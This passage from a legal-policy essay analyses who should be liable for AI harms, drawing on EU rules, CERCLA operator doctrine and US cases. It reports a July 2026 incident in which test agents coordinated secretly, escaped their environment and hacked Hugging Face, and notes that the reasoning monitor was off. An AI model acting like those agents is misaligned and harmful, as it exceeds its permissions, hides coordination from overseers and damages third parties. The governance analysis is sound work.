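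- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. A broader presumption applies in technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The injured person then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the example of a person who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

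Companies that are responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A company cannot reduce what it owes because a hacker exploited the defect, and it cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract. National law cannot cap the amount either. Few people sued under the 1985 version of the directive, and fewer won. Bertolini still expects few people to use the new version, because suing will remain expensive.

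### The losses it leaves out

Only individuals can claim compensation. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use for work. They cannot recover for damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work. Nor can they claim for purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination alone.

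The hospitals in the invented case would recover nothing under the directive for their $1.2 billion of damage, because they are organisations and the scanners were professional equipment. If the failed cooling had injured a patient, the patient could have sued the software firm and perhaps the developer. The hospitals could still bring any claims they had under national contract or negligence law, since the directive leaves those in place.

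### Is rented computing part of the product?

The directive does not mention rented AI chips, but a cloud company could be liable if its service counts as a component. Components include "related services", which the European Union defines as digital services integrated into or connected with a product, without which the product could not perform at least one of its functions.

Computing that runs a model easily fits those words, because the model cannot answer requests without it. The developer also chooses the cloud company and connects the model to its machines, which puts the service within the developer's control. According to the preamble, related services are covered because they affect safety as much as physical parts do. A data centre could do so if its failure stopped a medical system during an operation.

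On the other side, the preamble excludes "services as such". Its examples of related services, such as traffic data for a navigation system and remote temperature control for a smart fridge, do something specific to the product, whereas a cloud company rents a developer the same machines it rents to a bank or a film studio. The preamble also excludes internet access, even though many products need it as much as they need computing power, because the manufacturer doesn't control that access. A developer, however, chooses its own cloud company.

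The wording slightly favours treating the computing that runs a model as a related service, but not computing used only for training, because a finished model can run without the machines that trained it.

Even then, the cloud company could also argue that it isn't liable because it manufactures nothing. The definition of an "economic operator" includes a provider of a related service, but the article on who is liable mentions only the "manufacturer" of a defective component. An injured person would reply that a related service is by definition a component, so the company providing it must be the manufacturer, and that the EU would otherwise have had little reason to include such providers in the definition of an economic operator.

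This dispute will seldom decide a case, because a component maker is liable only if its own component was defective. In the invented case the chips and the cloud service worked normally, so the cloud company would owe nothing on either reading. It would be more likely to be liable if its weak security let an intruder alter the model. The developer would then probably be liable for the cloud company's defect as well as its own. Unlike CERCLA, the directive does not impose liability for ownership alone.

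### Parliament's frontend and backend operators

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) would have covered businesses that use AI as well as those that make it. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a regulation that assigned liability according to control over risk. The idea came from the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst, according to the University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of ‘frontend operator’* (2020).

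Parliament compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car, but recognised that an AI system may have more than one operator. The frontend operator is usually the business that decides to use the system. The backend operator keeps the underlying technology running and may have more control over the danger. The table compares these two definitions with CERCLA's definition of an operator.

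| | CERCLA operator, after *Bestfoods* | Frontend operator | Backend operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Manages, directs or conducts operations specifically related to pollution | Exercises a degree of control over a risk connected with the AI system's operation | Continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, and so has a degree of control over the risk |
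| Must it benefit? | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Likely candidate in the invented case | Not applicable | The maintenance company | The software firm or the developer, unless product liability law already covers it |

Parliament defined control as "any action of an operator that influences the operation of an AI-system". Like *Bestfoods*, this definition requires a company to act, so unused authority is not enough. But influencing an operation is much easier than managing it. Under a test like Parliament's, the wartime officials in *PPG* might well have counted as operators, because their advice influenced how much waste the plant produced.

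A cloud company that only rents out chips would probably not be a backend operator, because it provides support but does not define the model's features. It might become a frontend operator if it slowed or stopped the model's work, because it benefits through the rent and its action would influence the system. The company would therefore face less legal risk if it left a dangerous customer alone, which is the same problem that lenders complained of after *Fleet Factors*.

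Operators of AI systems on an official high-risk list would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance. Their only general defence would have been force majeure. For other systems, courts would have presumed the operator at fault unless it proved, for instance, that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every update. If a system had several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable, and would then have divided the compensation among themselves according to how much control each had.

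Organisations could have claimed for damaged property, so the hospitals would have had a case. But the proposal capped strict liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, shared among everyone harmed by the same operation of the system. Even if a court treated each hospital's shutdown as a separate operation, several hundred hospitals could have recovered only several hundred million euros in total. The cap did not apply to systems off the high-risk list, for which national law would have set the amount, so the hospitals could have recovered more if the agent had not been classed as high-risk.

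### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the more modest AI Liability Directive. It would have kept national fault-based rules but made cases easier to prove, through orders to disclose evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation. Unlike the product directive, it was meant to help with harms such as discrimination. In September 2024 the Parliament's research service recommended widening it and adding strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

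The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation, but that the proposal was already in trouble. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in October, according to the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

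### One party to sue

The Parliament published Bertolini's study eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal. In it, Bertolini agreed with Virkkunen that the directive would have produced inconsistent rules, but predicted that rules would also be inconsistent without it, because each country would develop its own law. Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with no cap on damages.

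The study also criticised Parliament's 2020 proposal for creating too many operators. Suppose a man with AI-controlled prosthetic arms crashes his car. He may have made a mistake, the arms may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have maintained them badly. Joint and several liability helps once a court has found several parties responsible, but it doesn't identify them, so the victim's family might have to sue everyone.

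The family could avoid this if the proposal were read to make each operator liable for any harm the system caused, whichever risk had led to it. Bertolini thinks this reading conflicts with the proposal and would make every operator buy insurance against the same accidents. The proposal's wording supports the reading more than he allows, since it makes the operator of a high-risk system liable for "any harm or damage" the system causes. His objection about the cost of duplicate insurance is stronger.

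Bertolini suggested giving the victim one obvious defendant, who could then recover money from companies further up the supply chain. The defendant could be a single operator, but he preferred either the provider or the deployer, depending on whose activity caused the harm. He took both terms from the AI Act, which would treat the maintenance company in the invented case as the deployer. Under his proposal, the hospitals could sue that company without proving a defect or carelessness if the scheduling agent counted as high-risk.

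This would work well for a damaged car or a broken scanner, but a maintenance company is unlikely to have $1.2 billion. It would have a right to recover the money from the developer, but that would be of little use to the hospitals if it went bankrupt first. Bertolini allowed that joint and several liability might be added to protect the victim, and it would probably be necessary for losses this large. His scheme would not apply to a cloud company that neither provides nor uses the AI system.

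The break-ins of 2026 revived the debate in Brussels over AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the centrist parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in October over whether to bring the rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talked with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the Parliament, about the gaps left by the rules' withdrawal, and noted that recent incidents had raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. The product directive may not cover such harm, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July, could rely on that defence.

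## Does an AI developer operate the computers it rents?

A developer that rents its computers owns neither the building nor the chips, so a rule copied from CERCLA would apply to it mainly as an operator. An operator has to operate a facility, and Congress defined "facility" with chemicals in mind. For AI, the facility could be the data centre, the cluster of chips that the developer rents, or the running model.

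### What plays the part of the facility

If the facility is the data centre, the owners at Abilene are Lancium and the investors behind the buildings, and the people who manage the power, cooling and doors look like the operators. But under *Bestfoods*, an operator must run the operations connected with the danger, and cooling a hall has little to do with what a model does to a hospital. A data centre may also hold many customers. A boundary that wide could make a film studio renting machines in the next hall liable for a model it had no right to control, much as Nurad's boundary would have made the furniture warehouse liable.

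The rented cluster is closer to the statute's wording, because CERCLA counts equipment as a facility. It also best matches the relationship between landlord and tenant. Oracle would be the owner, and OpenAI would be the operator because it decides what the chips compute. When a customer supplies its own chips to Oracle, the customer would be both owner and operator.

CERCLA's approach fits rented clusters poorly because the danger can leave with the developer. The law holds the next owner of a dump liable because the drums stay in the ground after the waste company leaves. A developer whose lease ends can copy its model to other machines and erase it from the old ones. The next tenant would then be the current operator of a cluster that no longer contains the dangerous model.

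The remaining candidate for the facility is the running model, which means the copies in operation and the tools, passwords and network access they have. The developer usually owns and runs the model. The chip owner is neither the model's owner nor its operator unless it takes part in running the model. A deployer that connects the model to a hospital's equipment may be a second operator, since CERCLA allows a facility to have several.

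The running model is the best fit for operator liability, which is meant to hold responsible whoever manages the dangerous thing. It is also the nearest equivalent to the narrow boundary that the Fourth Circuit drew around the tanks in *Nurad*. The definition has to include more than the model's weights. It also has to cover the model's tools and network access, because the tools and access determine what the model can reach.

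Treating the model as the facility takes the chip owner out of the owner class before anyone has argued about whether that owner should pay. CERCLA was also meant to find enough paying parties to spare the taxpayer, and the Bluff Road landlords paid although they controlled nothing. A legislature that wants compute owners to pay would do better to name them than to stretch the meaning of "facility" to include their chips.

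### Where the comparison weakens

Unlike a dump, which has one address, a model can be in many places at once, even inside one company. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. Six days later it shut down another saved version it had since found, according to its technical report on the incident. If each running copy counts as a facility, one developer may operate thousands of facilities, and people unknown to the developer may operate thousands more.

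Tenants also share machines. During the incident, OpenAI's agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, an AI cloud company, was running on Modal's platform. Modal said the agents had not compromised the platform itself. If the machine was the facility, Modal's customer and OpenAI's agents were both running the same part of it, the agents without permission, like the Supreme Court's saboteur. Treating the running model as the facility avoids this overlap, because OpenAI was running the agents wherever their commands were executed.

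The most serious difference is that AI agents usually do their damage on someone else's system. CERCLA applies wherever a hazardous substance has "come to be located". Read literally, that would make Hugging Face's servers a contaminated facility and Hugging Face liable. It would then need a defence, such as the one for the acts of third parties, which would require it to prove that it had taken precautions against foreseeable intruders. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face might have to show that the attack had no connection with their contract. Congress has separately protected some landowners whose neighbours contaminated their land, but on conditions. A rule for AI should therefore hold the operator of the system from which the agent acted liable, not the operator of the system it damaged.

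### Who ran what in July 2026

The incident began in OpenAI's own tests of how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test machines as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud", so at least some of the hardware probably belonged to another company. The main model involved was an internal research model OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part and ran with weaker safeguards than the version customers use.

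| System | Who ran it | Its part in the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines | OpenAI, on cloud computers | The agents started here |
| Server supplying software packages | OpenAI; another company, JFrog, wrote the program | The agents exchanged messages through it and reached the internet |
| Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, partly on a public cloud | The main target |
| Application on Modal | A customer of Modal | The agents used it as a relay |
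| Account on an unnamed service | One of that service's users | The agents used it for storage |

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server failed, OpenAI's security team found that someone had gained administrator access to it. The team took the server offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

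The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events and said the company did not know which model was behind them. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

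On 19 July an alarm about OpenAI's own systems set off another investigation. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Accounts differ on who discovered the problem. OpenAI (2026) wrote in that first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California later said in its lawsuit that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own systems raised the alarm, but nobody at the company connected it with Hugging Face at the time, and OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to confirm the link.

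*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on the scale of the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and saw more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI had detected or handled the incident, so the account of who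 knew what, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

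### Four ways of running a model

The three questions about control are whether a company had authority over an activity, whether it used that authority, and whether it used that authority over the operation that caused the harm. For a developer, the answers depend on how it runs the model.

A developer that trains a model on a leased cluster chooses the data, tasks and rewards, and decides when to stop. Because it has authority over the training and uses it throughout, the developer is plainly the operator if an agent causes harm during training. Such harm is a real possibility. On 13 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs tried to find a file by using someone else's exposed Hugging Face access token.

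Responsibility for harm that comes after training is harder to assign. Under CERCLA, whoever operated a site when waste was disposed of there is liable for a leak decades later, and a training run could be treated the same way if it left the model with a dangerous tendency. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems became more common during one training run. The training then reinforced them, which may have made the July attack more likely. But unlike a drum of waste, which can leak without any further decision, a trained model does nothing until someone runs it, so whoever runs it is usually the more natural operator.

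A developer most clearly operates rented computers when it tests agents on them, and OpenAI's role in the July incident meets every version of the legal test. OpenAI chose the tasks, launched the agents and left out the safeguards it applies to models it sells. It also had the power to stop the agents. On 20 July it blocked the test from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the test machines. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model. Deciding how to contain an agent is equivalent to deciding which lagoon takes the waste, so OpenAI also managed the specific operation that caused the harm.

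The decision of 27 June would matter even to a court that ignores unused authority, because OpenAI's staff looked into a problem in a test they were running and let the test continue, which is a way of managing it. The Baltimore tenants, by contrast, had never had anything to do with the tanks. The owner of the hardware is in a very different position from OpenAI. OpenAI says its own staff designed the test environment, investigated the alarms and closed the tests down, and renting out the machines would not by itself justify a yes to the second or third question.

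A developer that serves its model to customers through its own interface shares control with them. The customer sets the task and may connect the model to other systems. The developer can change the model, refuse a request or close an account, and it normally screens what the model does. A developer that processes each request on machines it directs is like Ott making chemicals to CPC's specifications, because the developer runs the process even when the customer's instructions are long.

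That doesn't make the developer the only operator. In the invented case, the developer ran the model that chose to shut down the hospital equipment, and the software firm built the agent that could do it without anyone's approval, so each managed part of the dangerous operation. If a cloud company ran the model for its own customers instead, the developer's control might be much weaker.

A developer has the least control over a model after releasing its weights for others to run. It cannot monitor their copies or switch them off. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but a right to sue after a breach is the sort of contingent power that the D.C. Circuit dismissed in *East Bay*. For example, when Hugging Face investigated the attack, the commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2,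 whose weights are public, on its own computers. GLM's developer had no part in that decision and could not have prevented it.

The same would have been true if the attackers had used GLM, a possibility that Hugging Face could not rule out when it disclosed the intrusion. Nobody outside the attackers' group could then have locked the weights the way OpenAI did. An operator rule based only on present control would therefore reward a developer for giving up the means to stop its model. CERCLA avoids part of this problem by holding past operators liable. The AI equivalent would be liability for releasing the weights, which the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill would impose for five years. Changes that other people make to the model would complicate any such claim.

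### The case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later. No cloud company is a named defendant.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about its precautions. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents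 more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. It also seeks the return of money or property OpenAI obtained improperly, any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state may argue for a much higher count, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. None of this would directly compensate Hugging Face for the cost of its response.

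In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. The case is less than three weeks old, and the state has yet to prove any of these allegations.

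Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, cited the incident when he introduced a package of AI bills. One of them, the Secure AI Development Act, would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Like a hazardous-waste permit, this requirement would apply before anyone is harmed. Another, the AI AGENT Act, would require online platforms to admit authorised agents acting for users. The firm notes that this bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when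 an agent does something its user never authorised.

### Control of the activity or of the outcome?

A developer can object that it should not count as the operator when it could not predict what its agents would do, because calling that "control" would make the word meaningless. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents got out partly through then-unknown flaws in another company's software.

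Under CERCLA, an operator must control the activity but need not control or foresee the particular outcome. The managers of a chemical plant don't decide when a drum will rust through or which well the solvent will reach. They are liable, even if they took reasonable care, because they ran the operation that left the drum there. In *PPG*, by contrast, the government knew about the waste but did not manage it, so it was not an operator.

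OpenAI managed many of the conditions its agents worked under in July. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. It also had not turned on the system that monitors models' written reasoning, which it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise the test systems. OpenAI could not have predicted which company its agents would attack, but it chose conditions that made some kind of attack much more likely.

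Unlike a drum, an agent can work around the barriers its developer has built. It still does not resemble the third party whose acts can excuse an owner under CERCLA, because a model is not a legal person whom anyone could sue in the developer's place. If the excuse applied whenever an agent defeated its safeguards, the developer would escape liability when the agent was most dangerous. JFrog is a legal person, but the flaw in its software was not the sole cause of the attack, which also depended on how OpenAI ran its tests.

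Foreseeability does matter in negligence law, so the objection has more force there, though less than it first appears. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the precise way it comes about, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. One case it cites is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (House of Lords, 1963), in which Post Office workers left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The boy won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody would have predicted the explosion.

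The argument works well for a hacking test, where unauthorised access to a computer is the obvious risk. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that causes a kind of harm nobody has seen before. If "AI may do something unexpected" counted as a kind of harm, every accident would be foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would not limit liability.

California has taken on the burden of showing that the danger was evident. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and relies on OpenAI's earlier warnings, its choice of test environment and the signs it missed. Under an operator rule like CERCLA's, the state would not need most of this evidence. It would have to prove that OpenAI ran the tests and that the harm came from them, and OpenAI has already acknowledged both in published reports.

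## When should a compute owner answer for its tenant?

An operator rule would probably spare any cloud company whose machines OpenAI used in July. Legislators who want compute owners to pay can choose from several rules. Under an ownership rule, a company is liable because it owns the machines, as the Bluff Road landlords were liable because they owned the land. Under a participation rule, it is liable only if it takes part in running the model, which is roughly how CERCLA treats lenders. Under a knowing-help rule, it is liable if it substantially helps a customer it knows is doing wrong. American courts already apply this rule to many kinds of wrong, and call it aiding and abetting.

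The result also depends on what the compute owner sells. Some owners lease bare machines, on which the tenant installs its own software, and do little more than keep the power and network running. Others manage the whole cluster, so their engineers schedule the tenant's jobs, tune the network and replace chips that fail during a training run. The largest cloud companies also sell access to developers' models through their own marketplaces. There, the cloud company may run the model, receive requests from customers and bill them, while the developer supplies the weights.

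| | Leases bare machines | Manages the cluster | Runs the model in its own marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership rule | Liable | Liable | Liable if it owns the machines |
| Participation rule | Not liable | Liable only if its staff take over decisions about the model | Liable |
| Knowing-help rule | Liable only if it knows of a wrong and provides more than routine service | Same test, but its staff are likelier to know and its service is less routine | Same test, but it handles the requests itself |

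In the invented case, an ownership rule would make the cloud company liable for the whole $1.2 billion, and the hospitals would only have to prove who owned the chips. The rule is simple, but the owner can be an odd defendant. If a marketplace ran the model on chips it leased from a bank, the bank would pay instead of the marketplace.

A participation rule would avoid that result. A company that leases bare machines would not be liable, and usually neither would one that manages a cluster, since replacing a failed chip is much like a landlord's repair. The cluster manager would become liable if its engineers began choosing the training data or deciding which safeguards to switch off for a test. The infrastructure exemption in the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill is similar.

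Under a knowing-help rule, the cloud company would not be liable on the original facts, because nobody there knew what the agent was doing. But the shutdowns went on for weeks. Suppose that after the first twenty hospitals lost power, one of them traced the commands to the cloud company's network and called its security desk. The company would then know much of what was happening, and it could still prevent most of the damage. If it ran a marketplace, it could do this by closing one account, but if it leased bare machines, it might have to disconnect thousands of unrelated customers along with the developer.

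Even then, the hospitals would have to show that someone else had committed a wrong that the cloud company aided. An AI agent cannot commit one, because it isn't a legal person. If the developer, the software firm and the maintenance company had all been careful, there might be no wrong for the cloud company to have aided and abetted, however much it knew.

### Google and Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida court allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. The case also tested whether a company that supplied computing could be liable. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's developer, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

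On the facts alleged in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Google did much more than rent compute to Character Technologies. The company's two founders had built a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, and Google refused on safety grounds but encouraged them to keep developing the technology. They left that November to start the company. In May 2023 Google began supplying it with cloud services, including the chips that powered its model, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the model and rehired both founders.

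Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services was not aiding and abetting. In May 2025 the court let both theories against Google go forward. The court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it decided only that they would be enough to hold Google liable if she proved them.

The first theory was that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in integrating a component into the product and the integration made the product defective. The court said it would not be enough that the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that without Google's chips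 the app "wouldn't be a product". The court thought this involvement supported the claim that Google had helped integrate its models into the app.

The alleged defect was that the model imitated a human too well, and nobody suggested that the chips were faulty. Google's cloud services mattered only as evidence of how closely it had worked on the product, and they are fairly weak evidence because every AI product needs chips. The court cited an earlier case in which a company's work with a car maker to design car seats did not count as substantial participation. Google's history with the founders probably mattered more than the cloud contract.

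To claim that Google aided and abetted the wrong, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of it and substantially assisted it. It was not enough that Google should have known. The court found sufficient support in Google's internal research, in which employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that the court could not yet consider what Google did about those warnings after 2021, or how Character Technologies had changed the model. Such evidence might have defeated the claim later.

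The court relied on the cloud services again for the substantial assistance requirement. Providing routine business services does not normally count as assisting a customer's wrongdoing, but the court thought Google's services were different because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and met Character Technologies' specific needs. By that standard, renting out almost any large AI cluster would count as substantial assistance, and only the knowledge requirement would protect the owner.

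Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the app's "digital infrastructure", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That is a broad reading of the ruling, because the court relied on Google's contribution to the model as well as the computers Google supplied. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

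In January 2026, before the case reached trial, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### Knowledge without intent

The Florida court had to distinguish *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and had not done enough to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because failing to stop a customer is not usually the same as helping it. The group had used the platforms "just like everyone else", and the companies had given it no special treatment.

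The Court left some room for claims against suppliers. It said a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group amounted to help. Its example was a 1943 case in which a drug company mailed a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. A compute owner might be in a similar position if it let an anonymous customer with no plausible business rent enough chips to run thousands of hacking agents. OpenAI's use of cloud computers for research would not look unusual.

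The Supreme Court went further in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). Music companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, over songs that its subscribers downloaded illegally. Cox had kept accounts connected after receiving repeated notices about them, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the justices reversed the verdict because copyright law requires intent. Even if a provider knows that a particular customer will infringe, it is liable for contributing to the infringement only if it encouraged it or provided a service "tailored to that infringement".

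*Cox* makes the Florida court's reasoning about Google look weaker. Google had adapted its services to Character Technologies, but no one suggested that it had adapted them to harm teenagers. A company that builds a cluster to a developer's specifications also tailors its service to the customer, but under the *Cox* test that would matter only if the developer wanted the cluster for something unlawful.

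Neither decision controls the hospitals' case, because *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism law and *Cox* interpreted copyright law. The hospitals would sue under state law, and state courts can set their own standard for knowing help. But the Florida court used *Taamneh* when it applied state law, and other courts may use *Cox* the same way. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but said the majority had unnecessarily limited secondary liability. She would have left room for aiding-and-abetting claims in copyright cases.

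Another copyright doctrine, vicarious liability, may be a greater risk for marketplaces. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it does not know about the specific infringement. Courts have applied this doctrine to the owners of entertainment venues where musicians played songs without permission. Cox avoided this liability because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did. A company that leases bare machines for a fixed rent is in a similar position. A marketplace that takes a share of the price of every request, and can refuse requests, is closer to the entertainment venue. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the case, so the doctrine still applies, though only to copyright.

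After the hospital's call, ordinary negligence would probably be a better claim than aiding and abetting. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone else's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. The paper discusses developers and leaves cloud companies for later work, but further shutdowns are plainly foreseeable to a cloud company once a hospital has called. The hospitals would still need to show that the cloud company owed them a duty. In *Garcia*, the court found a duty partly because the defendants were in a position to control the risk.

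### Duties to check customers

A legislature can also tell compute owners what to do, without making them pay for whatever their tenants cause. California's legislature tried this in SB 1047, a 2024 bill mainly about developers. It would have covered anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train one of the large models the bill regulated, the cluster's operator would have had to:

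- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose;
- assess whether it intended to train such a model;
- check again before each later use on that scale;
- log the internet addresses and times of access;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly all the machines the customer was using to train or run models.

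The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million in total for related breaches of these duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, puts no such duties on cluster operators.

In the invented case, SB 1047 would have required the cloud company to know who the developer was and to have a way of stopping it. The company could have met both requirements without knowing that an agent was about to turn off a hospital's cooling. The law would have helped mainly after the telephone call, because an owner that has already identified its tenants and tested its shutdown procedure can act in minutes. If the company had breached the law, the hospitals might also have used the breach as evidence against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts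 often treat a violation of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, if the law was meant to prevent that sort of harm.

The U.S. Commerce Department proposed customer checks in January 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report transactions that could lead to a foreign person training certain large AI models. The reporting duty covered models that could be used in malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

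Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the proposal as covering services on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". This plainly included bare machines and managed clusters. It probably excluded marketplaces whose customers can only send requests to a finished model, although they are better placed than any other compute owners to see misuse.

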